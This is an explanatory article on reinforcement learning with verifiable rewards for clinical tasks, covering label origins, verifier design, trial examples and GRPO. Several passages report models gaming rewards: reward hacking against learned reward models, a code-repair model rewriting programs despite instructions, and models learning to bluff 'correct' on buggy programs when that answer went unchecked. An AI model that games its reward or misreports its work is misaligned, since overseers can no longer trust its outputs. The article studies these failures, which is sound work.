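# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in clinical research, and the clinical tasks it cannot cover

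## What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is, and what a clinical label is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each question many times, the program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Developers built the method on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and rarely disputed. Clinical research has such questions too, such as how many patients in a trial died or whether someone is old enough to join it. But it also has many questions on which two good doctors, reading the same notes, will reasonably disagree.

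### From predicting text to passing a check

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the guess is off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, over enough text, the network forms internal representations of patterns that nobody programmed.

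Pretraining produces a model that has learned a lot about medicine, because people write a lot about it, but the model is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this difficulty to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training.

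Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct kind of post-training. People write example responses, and training raises the probability that the model will produce them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data and fine-tuned the company's GPT-3 model on roughly 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations. Writing every example by hand takes a lot of work, and a model trained to copy examples may not get much better than them.

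In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses instead of writing them. The OpenAI contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score estimating how much the contractors would like it. The language model then wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the reward is a learned estimate of people's preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly the preferences of their labellers and researchers.

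RLVR keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model's guess with a verifier, a program or rule that compares the model's answer with a label and returns a score. The label is the stored answer that the verifier treats as correct, wherever it came from. Its origin matters in medicine because a label can be wrong. If someone typed 76 into the answer file when the true value is 77, the label is 76, and training will reward 76.

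Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two kinds of scoring. A model can explain opportunity cost well in many ways, and scoring an explanation means judging its clarity and completeness, so RLHF needs a reward model. When the question is the sum of the primes below 20, the model writes out its working and puts the final number in a marked box. A few lines of code extract the number and compare it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For a programming question, the verifier runs the model's program on test inputs and checks the output.

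The objective fits on one line. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, write it as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D,\;\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \equiv y^*\}\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training set $D$, $y^*$ is its label, and $y$ is a response drawn from the model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$. The bracket is 1 when the response counts as equivalent to the label and 0 otherwise, so training searches for the weights whose responses pass this check most often. A verifier may accept an equivalent answer that is not identical to the label, such as 0.5 for 1/2, if its author wrote it to do so.

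### Where the method came from

Lambert notes that rewarding a learner for right answers is about as old as reinforcement learning itself. In 2022 and 2023, several groups used known correct answers to encourage better chains of reasoning in language models, though on a smaller scale than later work. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from 2024, when Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3, a family of open models whose post-training included a simple reward for correct answers. They had first called the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". "Verifiable" is broader because it includes tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a program to compute the Fibonacci numbers, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

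OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made the method famous. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a great deal about its own training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest early account of what a model can learn when its only reward comes from a check on its output.

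They began with a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit what the model tried. The verifier compared final answers to mathematics questions with stored answers, and ran code for programming questions against test cases. A second reward, which counted equally, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer in separate marked places. Neither reward assessed the content of the reasoning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against the others at the same question, updated the model's weights. The run lasted 10,400 steps.

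On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human entrant. Its responses also grew longer. It began checking its work and trying other approaches, and at one point it started using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step. Nobody had given it examples of this behavior. Longer, more careful working earned more reward because it led to the right answer more often.

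The model's answers were also unpleasant to read because they mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make the finished DeepSeek-R1, the team added supervised fine-tuning and a later round of reinforcement learning that included learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The score on the mathematics examination rose only slightly, from 77.9% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers to general instructions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. This suggests that training against the check had already produced nearly all of the mathematical skill but little of what makes a general answer good.

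Guo and colleagues used those learned reward models in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring without doing better work. They left open how to scale the method to tasks such as writing, which have no reliable check. They also reported that tests for large software-engineering tasks take so long to run that they did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, and the model improved little on them.

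Other developers quickly followed. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models. *MInTRL* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the method has also moved beyond single questions to agents, which are models that call tools and act over many steps, with a check on whether the task got done. Medical researchers have adopted the method too, so far mostly for imaging. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey dozens of medical systems. One of them, Med-R1, a small model trained with GRPO on eight kinds of medical image, improved on its starting accuracy by about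 30%.

### One trial, from protocol to systematic review

An invented trial can illustrate most of the vocabulary of clinical research. Suppose a company has a new anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot. It hopes the drug will prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart.

Before any patient takes a tablet, the investigators write a protocol that fixes how the trial will run. Their trial has two arms, or treatment groups. A computer randomly assigns each patient to the intervention arm, which gets the new drug, or the control arm, which gets the usual one, so the two groups should differ only by chance at the start.

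The protocol lists the eligibility criteria. The inclusion criteria, which a patient must meet, are a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and an age of 65 or more. The exclusion criteria, any of which keeps a patient out, are kidney function below a stated level, a major bleed in the past six months, and any other condition that the investigator judges would make taking part unsafe.

In the protocol, the investigators also name the primary endpoint, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. They choose stroke within three years. Based on earlier studies, they expect 6% of control patients to have a stroke in that time, and they hope the new drug will lower that to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, they need about 1,860 patients per arm. They set the sample size at 2,000 per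 arm to allow for dropouts.

They then enter the design in a trial registry, a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry records the arms, criteria, endpoint and planned sample size. Later it also shows whether the trial finished or stopped early, and often the results.

Some years later, the investigators publish their results in a journal. In the control arm, 118 of 2,000 patients had a stroke, compared with 84 of 2,000 in the intervention arm. The risk ratio is the risk in the intervention arm divided by the risk in the control arm, here 84/118, or 0.71. Its 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from 0.54 to 0.94.

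One trial rarely settles a question, so another team carries out a systematic review. They search for every trial of the drug using a method fixed in advance, decide which ones qualify, and copy out the numbers from each (data extraction). They find two smaller trials, with risk ratios of 0.79 and 0.85. A meta-analysis combines all three trials, giving more weight to the more precise results, and produces a pooled risk ratio of 0.76, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.93. The effect looks a little smaller than in the first trial and somewhat more certain.

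### Two questions about the same trial

Suppose a model is asked how many patients in a trial's control arm had a stroke. A reviewer has copied the number from the published paper into a table, and a program compares the model's answer with the table. An answer of 118 scores 1, while an answer of 84, which the model took from the wrong column, scores 0. Creating the label still requires human judgment. If the paper also reports an analysis restricted to patients who kept taking their tablets, that analysis may show 109 strokes in the control arm, so the person writing the question has to specify which count to report. Once they do, there is little room for disagreement about the correct answer.

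A 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation is being considered for the trial. Her kidney function is just above the cut-off, she lives alone, and she has fallen twice this year. Parts of her eligibility are as checkable as the stroke count, because a program can compare her age with 65 and her kidney result with the limit. But one exclusion rests on the investigator's judgement, and two doctors who have both read her notes correctly can disagree about it. One would exclude her because she could fall, hit her head and have a bleed that the drug makes worse. The other would include her because frail people like her will be taking the drug if it reaches the market, and their doctors would learn very little from a trial without them.

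The training set could still store an answer. If the hospital enrolled the patient, for example, it might record "eligible". That record is technically a label, and a verifier can check a model's answer against it. But training then rewards the model for agreeing with one doctor's judgment on one occasion, and having that judgment on record does not establish that it can be trusted.

Zhu and colleagues sort the checks that arise naturally in clinical work by how long they take to arrive. Some are immediate, such as whether the figures in a report agree with one another (118 and 84 strokes should add up to the 202 in the abstract). Rules for templates and guidelines are also easy to automate. A tissue sample may confirm or refute a reading of a scan days or months later. Patient outcomes come last. Zhu and colleagues regard them as the ultimate test, but warn that they are slow and that other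 causes also affect them. Even when the outcome is known, it may not show whether enrolling the woman of 79 was the right decision. If she joins and has a bleed in the second year, the decision may still have been sound, given what anyone knew at the time.

### What the reward carries

A verifier marks each response as a pass or a fail, and training uses only this score. The reward therefore does not favor either of two responses with the same score. For example, a model receives a reward of 1 whether it finds the correct answer, 118, in the right table or guesses it from a half-remembered abstract.

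DeepSeek's model picked up habits of self-checking that no one had demonstrated, because those habits helped its final answers pass. The reward does not encourage behavior that has no effect on the score. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing tests. They instructed the model to correct the code rather than rewrite it from scratch, but it learned to rewrite it anyway. The new code passed the tests, which did not measure how much of the original program remained, although a programmer reading the repair would care about that.

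A more worrying case arises when the verifier can check only one of two verdicts. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and the verifier could test that input. No finite set of tests can prove a program correct in general, so the verifier rewarded "correct" without checking it. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" therefore always earns a reward $b$. The honest answer earns a reward $r$ only if the model's input makes the program fail, which happens with some probability $p$, so its average reward is $pr$. One of their models started with $p$ at about 0.74. If the two rewards had been equal, answering "correct" on a buggy program would have earned that model more on average.

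The training results largely matched that arithmetic. No run in which $pr$ exceeded $b$ at the start ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. When $pr$ started below $b$, most runs collapsed into bluffing, although a few that started just below $b$ recovered as the model got better at finding failing inputs. Greatly increasing the reward for "buggy" was not a solution, because when $pr$ was three times $b$, both of the code models tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

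Patient eligibility is similarly lopsided. A program can check an exclusion based on a bleed recorded in March by looking up that entry, but whether "no exclusion applies" is true depends on the whole record and on anything nobody wrote down. Rewarding that answer unchecked could well teach a model to give it too often.

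## Deciding whether a clinical task has a label that can be checked

A team can judge whether RLVR suits a clinical task before training, by examining the labels it would use. A stored answer is not enough to make a task suitable, because almost any task can have one, including deciding whether a 79-year-old woman should join a trial.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei looks for tasks where everyone agrees what a good solution is, where a check takes seconds and can run on many solutions at once, and where the result closely tracks the quality of the solution. Ideally, the check also ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Mathematics and programming fit these criteria well. But Wei says little about who wrote the answer key or how many questions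 there are, and both matter a great deal in medicine.

For clinical tasks, a usable label needs to meet five conditions:

1. One answer: the question has a single right answer, or a closed set of equivalent ones.
2. Independent source: the label comes from somewhere other than the model in training.
3. Cheap comparison: a computer can compare an answer with the label quickly and reliably.
4. Enough examples: there are enough labelled cases to learn from, including the rare kinds.
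5. Agreement means good work: a model that matches the label has usually done the task well.

### How tasks fail the conditions

A model is asked which drug a 50-year-old man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure should start. Guidelines offer several reasonable first choices. If the label is only amlodipine, the model gets no reward for answering chlorthalidone, even though many doctors would choose it. Including every acceptable drug in the label would fix this, provided someone can list them all.

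Exam questions have the same problem, though less often. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested a model on 1,149 questions from MedQA, a widely used set based on the US medical licensing exam. The model gave a ranked list of answers to each question instead of choosing from options. 233 lists contained the official answer, and another 43 lacked it but contained an answer that medical experts had marked as valid. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, tried to remove such questions before training. They started with 192,000 exam questions and dropped the easy ones, those with several correct answers, and any that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, which left about 40,000.

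Labels become a problem when nobody has time to write them and the model supplies its own. Suppose a model reads each of 10,000 clinic notes several times to find the smokers, and the developers use its most common answer for each note as the label. If the model regularly misreads "denies tobacco" as a sign of smoking, training will reward the misreading. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on multiple-choice medical questions. The model's answers became much more uniform, but its most common answer was right no more often than before.

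Training on the majority answer can fail when questions have only a few answer options. In experiments on competition mathematics problems, this training steadily improved accuracy when answers were free-form. When the same problems had four options each, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Wrong free-form answers tend to differ from one another, so few of them match a wrong label. With four options, many different mistakes lead to the same letter, and if that letter is the majority answer, training rewards them all.

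Labels from a different model are less circular, but they include that model's mistakes. *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on written exam questions and another on medical image questions that GPT-3.5 had generated from journal articles. The exam questions produced the larger gain, even on tests that involved images. Errors in the generated questions are a plausible reason, although the two sets differ in other ways.

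Comparing an answer with its label is hard when the correct answer has many names. The answer "blood clot in the lung" should match the label "pulmonary embolism", but a simple text comparison will reject it. Chen and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand and found that text matching was right in 70.5% to 74.5% of cases, compared with 94.5% to 96.5% for GPT-4o. In tests by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9% on short written answers under exact matching and 49.2% when another model judged whether the meaning was the same. Doctors could judge answers more accurately still, but they could not mark the more than five million answers that DeepSeek's first run produced.

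A hospital that sees three cases of a rare tumor a year will not collect enough to train on, however good the labels are. A dataset can also have too few cases of a common disease, because most patients will not develop it. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) trained models to predict diagnoses from electronic health records. They had so few patients who went on to have a heart attack that they could prepare only several hundred worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, and they suspect this is partly why the fine-tuning did not help on that task.

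The raw number of questions can also be misleading, because a model learns little from questions it always or never gets right. Huang and colleagues had a small model try each question 16 times and removed those it never solved or solved at least seven times, which left 16,512 of their 23,493 written questions.

A label can meet every other condition and still reward bad clinical practice. For example, a model might give the standard dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, without looking at the patient's kidney results. If this patient's kidneys are fine, the standard dose matches the label and the model earns full reward. It will then do the same for the next patient, whose kidneys are failing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes the general point that whether a medication decision was sound may depend on what the model checked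 first, including allergies and other drugs.

### What a label proves depends on where it came from

The origin of a clinical task's label is a better guide to whether the label can be trusted than the form of the answer. *Med-U1* (2025) groups tasks by form into multiple choice, numbers and free text, with a different check for each. This grouping helps with writing a verifier, but it doesn't show whether the label is trustworthy. For example, "eligible" looks the same whether a program worked it out from the patient's age or a doctor decided it after reading the notes for ten minutes.

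Some labels come from a formula. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation by adding points for age, sex and other illnesses. A 79-year-old woman gets two points for being 75 or older and one for being female, so she scores at least 3. A verifier can easily compare numbers. The reward in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) allows a small margin on some calculations so that rounding does not count as an error.

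A formula can be used to check a label only for a given set of inputs, which a person or program must first extract from the patient's notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of labels in MedCalc-Bench, a popular collection of medical calculations. AI reviewers flagged suspicious labels in 40 of the 55 types of calculation in the test set. Some labels were based on misread notes or points added up wrongly, and some questions could not be answered from the notes. A physician who looked at seven of the flagged cases agreed with the reviewers on all seven, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even a correctly calculated risk score does not settle whether the patient should take an anticoagulant.

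Other labels are copied from a document, like the 118 strokes in the control arm. They show that the document contains that figure, if it was copied correctly. Software often makes mistakes in copying. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), an emergency physician reviewed 241 stored answers about hospital records and rated only 44% fully correct. None of the answers about medication changes were fully correct, because the software had confused drugs given in the hospital with drugs prescribed for home. An automatic keyword checker agreed with the physician only 54.2% of the time, and when it wrongly failed an answer, the stored answer was usually at fault. Although this was one physician's opinion, a team would have needed to fix the stored answers before the checker.

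An exam key shows which answers the examiners wanted, and these are usually also good medicine, at least in the country and year of the exam. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions without seeing the key, and each agreed with it only 51% to 59% of the time. However, the researchers had picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong according to the key. This would favor both hard questions and faulty keys, so the result is weak evidence about MedQA as a whole. The researchers also suggest that some disagreements reflect differences between British and American practice. A physician who reviewed samples from four popular question sets for *Medmarks* (2026) did find some faulty questions, which nobody could answer because they referred to a missing image or summary.

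Models can make it easier to find answer keys that may be wrong. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 exam and research questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. They inspected by hand the questions on which at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Such agreement does not show that the key is wrong, since models share misconceptions, but these questions are a sensible place to start looking.

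Many other labels in clinical research record what somebody decided. A registry shows that a sponsor chose stroke within three years as its primary endpoint, but not whether this was better than counting strokes and deaths together. The sponsor may have chosen it because it needed fewer patients or because a regulator had accepted it before. A reviewer's decision to exclude a study from a systematic review shows how one person applied the criteria. The label is stronger if two reviewers decided separately and then settled their differences, as they do in careful reviews, but it still records a judgement.

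Finally, a label can come from what happened later, such as a diagnosis within a year or a trial that stopped early. A great advantage of these labels is that nobody's opinion directly decides them, but people's decisions still affect what gets recorded. High cholesterol, for instance, enters the record only if someone orders a blood test. A trial may stop early because the drug was harmful or worked unusually well, or because the company ran out of money, and a registry entry of only "terminated" doesn't distinguish these reasons.

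Later events also contain chance, and a pass-or-fail reward handles chance badly. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of a heart attack within a year and nothing in their records tells them apart. A model that answers "no" every time will be right about 70 times, and no other way of answering does better on average. It would also answer "no" if the risk were 5%. In general, if the true risk is $p$, the best average reward available is

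$$\max(p,\;1-p)$$

and the model earns it by always giving the likelier answer. The reward never teaches it the difference between 5% and 30%, although a doctor would treat those patients quite differently.

Some diseases are also harder to predict from a patient's record. Lin and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on patients who got the disease and the accuracy on those who did not, so guessing scores 50%. Their best models reached 81.8% for pancreatic cancer but only 62.5% for high cholesterol. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much nobody could have predicted.

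### Twelve tasks compared

The tasks in the table run roughly from most to least suited to RLVR. The last column gives the condition most likely to cause trouble for each task.

| Task | Label | Origin of label | Comparison | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a stroke-risk score from a note | The score | Formula | Same number | Agreement means good work: a misread note makes the label wrong |
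| Check age and kidney function against a trial's limits | Meets them or does not | Formula | Same verdict | One answer: the record may hold several kidney results |
| Count the strokes in one arm of a published trial | The count | Document | Same number | One answer: the paper may report several analyses |
| Answer a licensing exam question with options | A letter | Exam key | Same letter | Agreement means good work: the options give hints |
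| Name a diagnosis without options | A disease | Exam key | Same meaning | Cheap comparison: diseases have many names |
| Screen a study for a systematic review | Include or exclude | Recorded decision | Same verdict | Enough examples: reviewers include few studies |
| Predict pancreatic cancer within a year | Diagnosed or not | Later event | Same verdict | Enough examples: few patients develop it |
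| Predict whether a trial will stop early | Stopped or completed | Later event | Same verdict | Agreement means good work: money and luck play a part |
| Decide whether a patient should join a trial | Enrolled or not | Recorded decision | Same verdict | One answer: investigators can disagree |
| Choose a trial's primary endpoint | The sponsor's choice | Recorded decision | Same meaning | One answer: several endpoints may be defensible |
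| Write a radiology report | A radiologist's report | Recorded decision | Findings checked one by one | Cheap comparison: wording and emphasis matter |
| Tell a patient that a cancer has spread | None | None | None | One answer: the right words depend on the patient |

The order is debatable, and a team's own data can change it. For example, a hospital with excellent records of why it turned patients away from trials might move trial eligibility screening up several rows.

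### Verifiability is a matter of degree

Most clinical tasks can be only partly checked. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) places rewards on a scale from weakly to strongly verifiable, depending on how clearly and reliably a model's behavior can be checked. A radiology report falls in the middle. In their survey of medical systems, Zhu and colleagues describe rewards that check a report's findings and measurements, which are much of what the reader needs. It is harder to check whether the report gives the dangerous finding enough prominence.

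Answers to open questions are often only partly right. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer may be incomplete, or correct apart from one error that could hurt the patient. A single pass-or-fail grade loses this information.

One practical way to place a task on the scale is to have two clinicians label the same 100 cases independently. Suppose they agree on 98 of the 100 when counting strokes reported in papers, but on only 75 when deciding whether a patient should join a trial. The two disagreements about strokes are probably slips that rereading the paper will fix. The 25 disagreements about patients may remain however long the clinicians discuss them. If a model trained on one clinician's decisions matches that clinician 90% of the time, it may have learned the clinician's habits more than how to judge patients well.

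A team can also make a task easier to check with some work in advance. Wei gives the example of programming exercises, where reading someone's code is tedious but running it against prepared tests is quick. Similarly, in data extraction, the team can specify that the stroke count should include every patient the trial randomized. For eligibility, it can split the decision into separate criteria so that a program can check the simple ones. A reward on those simple criteria does not improve the investigator's judgement about safety.

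### What changes when an open task becomes multiple choice

A more drastic way to make a task checkable is to make it multiple choice, so that the model replies with a letter. This format is popular because a standard answer makes the reward easy to write, whereas an open question may have several acceptable answers and no standard one, as *Beyond MedQA* (2025) notes. But recognizing a diagnosis on a list is a different task from thinking of it, and clinicians are not given a list when they see a patient.

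Models score lower on medical questions when the answer options are removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the options, using another model to mark the free answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models built for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a smaller but similar drop for diagnosis, from 76.9% to 57.0%, averaged over seven models and five datasets. On one set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

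Some of this drop may come from the questions themselves, because "Which of the following is the best next step?" can have several good answers once the options are removed. Taveekitworachai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having a model rewrite only the questions that made sense without options. Seven of the 15 models they tested scored more than three points higher on the rewritten questions than on the multiple-choice questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58.7% to 49.2%. A model's score with options is therefore a poor guide to its score without them.

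A related risk is that a model trained on multiple-choice questions may do poorly when it has to write its own answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared two models that started from the same base model and learned from the same multiple-choice questions through RLVR. Both scored about 40% on multiple choice. On short written answers, one scored 46.3%, slightly above the base model's 43.2%, while the other, AlphaMed, scored 9.5%. AlphaMed had trained for about twice as many steps and without a separate reward for answer format. The researchers suggested both as possible causes, but varying each one in smaller experiments made little difference. Multiple-choice training evidently can produce a model that answers open questions well, but it isn't safe to assume this of any particular model.

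Short lists also reward guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues ran into this when they sorted patients into three groups for trial matching and sampled 12 answers per patient to see what the model could already do. A model guessing evenly among three verdicts would get at least one right for more than 99% of patients, since

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{12}\approx 0.992$$

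They therefore used a stricter measure that required the model to be right consistently. Chen and colleagues also worried about guessing when they built HuatuoGPT-o1, but they instead rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones and kept the correct option as the label.

Even writing tasks can be turned into multiple choice. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, showed a model two responses to the same request and rewarded it for picking the one that an existing dataset marked as better. When they trained only on these choices, the model's own responses became very short. They fixed this by mixing in a little ordinary training with a reward model. The result beat training with the reward model alone by an average of 2.6 to 3.3 points across seven tests of chat, writing and following instructions, none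 of them medical. Training on choices seems to have improved the model's writing, but it had to be combined with some training on writing itself.

A developer could treat breaking bad news the same way. The model would read two transcripts of a doctor telling a woman that her cancer has spread, and earn a reward for picking the one that a panel of patients preferred. The verifier could easily check the answer, but the model would only learn to predict the panel's preference. It would never have to produce a reply when the woman asks how long she has to live.

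## Writing the reward and running the training

Medical calculation is a good example of how a team turns a label it trusts into a reward and runs the training, because the arithmetic is easy to see and several groups have trained models on the same questions. Most of these groups use MedCalc-Bench, whose current test set has 20 questions for each of 55 medical calculators. *Medmarks* explains that some of these calculators apply an equation to the patient's measurements, while others add up points for the criteria the patient meets.

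### From the prompt to a reward

One question concerns an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The model has to find these values in his notes and work out his creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, show the calculation, which uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

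$$\frac{(140-87)\times 48}{72\times 1.4}\approx 25.24\ \text{mL/min}$$

For their training recipe, EHRMind, Lin and colleagues built each prompt from the patient's note, the question and instructions. The model had to reason inside one marked block, put a short answer inside a second, and then stop. A parser (a few lines of code) extracts the contents of the answer block. If the model writes "his clearance is about 25" in its last sentence but omits the answer block, the parser will miss the answer, even though a human reader would find it.

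The verifier then compares the extracted answer with the label. Exact match works for an option letter or a risk score of 3, but poorly for decimals. The stored answer for this patient is 25.2381, so exact match would reject 25.24. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) reports in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* that the benchmark accepts anything within 5% of the label when the calculator is an equation, which here means 23.98 to 26.50. The training reward in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* allows only 1%.

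The width of the margin can decide whether a sensible answer passes. Another question is how much dexamethasone, a steroid, is equivalent to 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. The label is 6.029 mg, but the usual ratio of 0.75 mg to 20 mg gives 6.11 mg. The difference is probably due to the benchmark's code rounding the ratio. An answer of 6.11 mg passes with a 5% margin but fails with a 1% margin.

The margin also affects how well training runs. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-R1*, found that a very narrow margin slowed learning because so few answers passed, while a very wide one made training unstable. They settled on a fixed reward for landing inside the margin, a penalty for landing outside it, and a bonus that grows as the answer $v$ approaches the label $v^*$:

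$$\exp\left(-\frac{|v-v^*|}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks as the error grows. If $\tau$ is 1, a perfect answer earns a bonus of 1 and an answer off by 1 earns 0.37. A single value of $\tau$ would not suit every calculator, since an error of 1 is small for a clearance of 25 mL/min and large for a dose of 6 mg. Wang and colleagues also rewarded the model for writing a valid formula. A stronger language model judged the formula, so that part of the reward was not a simple calculation.

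When an answer is a list, the verifier can measure its overlap with the label. Suppose the label lists a patient's risk factors as hypertension, diabetes and heart failure, and the model answers hypertension, diabetes and a previous stroke. The lists share two of four distinct items, so the reward could be 0.5. The reward should not count only the share of the label's items that the model found, because the model could then earn full marks by listing every possible condition.

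Most teams also reward the model for following the format, so that the parser can extract its answer. In experiments on exam questions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*MED-RLVR*, 2025) gave −1 for a badly formatted response, 0 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 1 for a well-formatted right one. When they also penalised wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly, and the model more often gave its answer at the start of its reasoning instead of working towards it.

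### From the rewards to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy, meaning the rule that turns a prompt into a response. Each complete response sampled from it is a rollout. The sampling is partly random, so rollouts for the same question differ. EHRMind samples 12 rollouts per question, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $j$ is

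$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than its group's average, and training will make it more likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the creatinine question and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. In general, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, the two advantages are

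$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

so a rare success counts for a lot. One correct rollout in eight gets +2.65, while each of seven correct ones gets only +0.38.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question, even if one attempt was nearly right and another was absurd. It also learns nothing from a question it always answers correctly.

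Huang and colleagues gave +1 to a correct, well-formatted answer and −1 to anything else. In GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Adding a third value, such as a separate penalty for bad formatting, changes the advantages.

GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase the following objective:

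$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_jA_j,\ \text{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_j=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_j\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_j\mid q)}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training questions and the groups sampled for them.
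- $q$ is the prompt and $o_j$ is the $j$th rollout in its group.
- $\pi_\theta(o_j\mid q)$ is the probability that the model now gives to that rollout. $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the model as it was when it produced the group.
- $\rho_j$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. It starts at 1 and rises as the rollout becomes more likely.
- clip holds $\rho_j$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number.
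- $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

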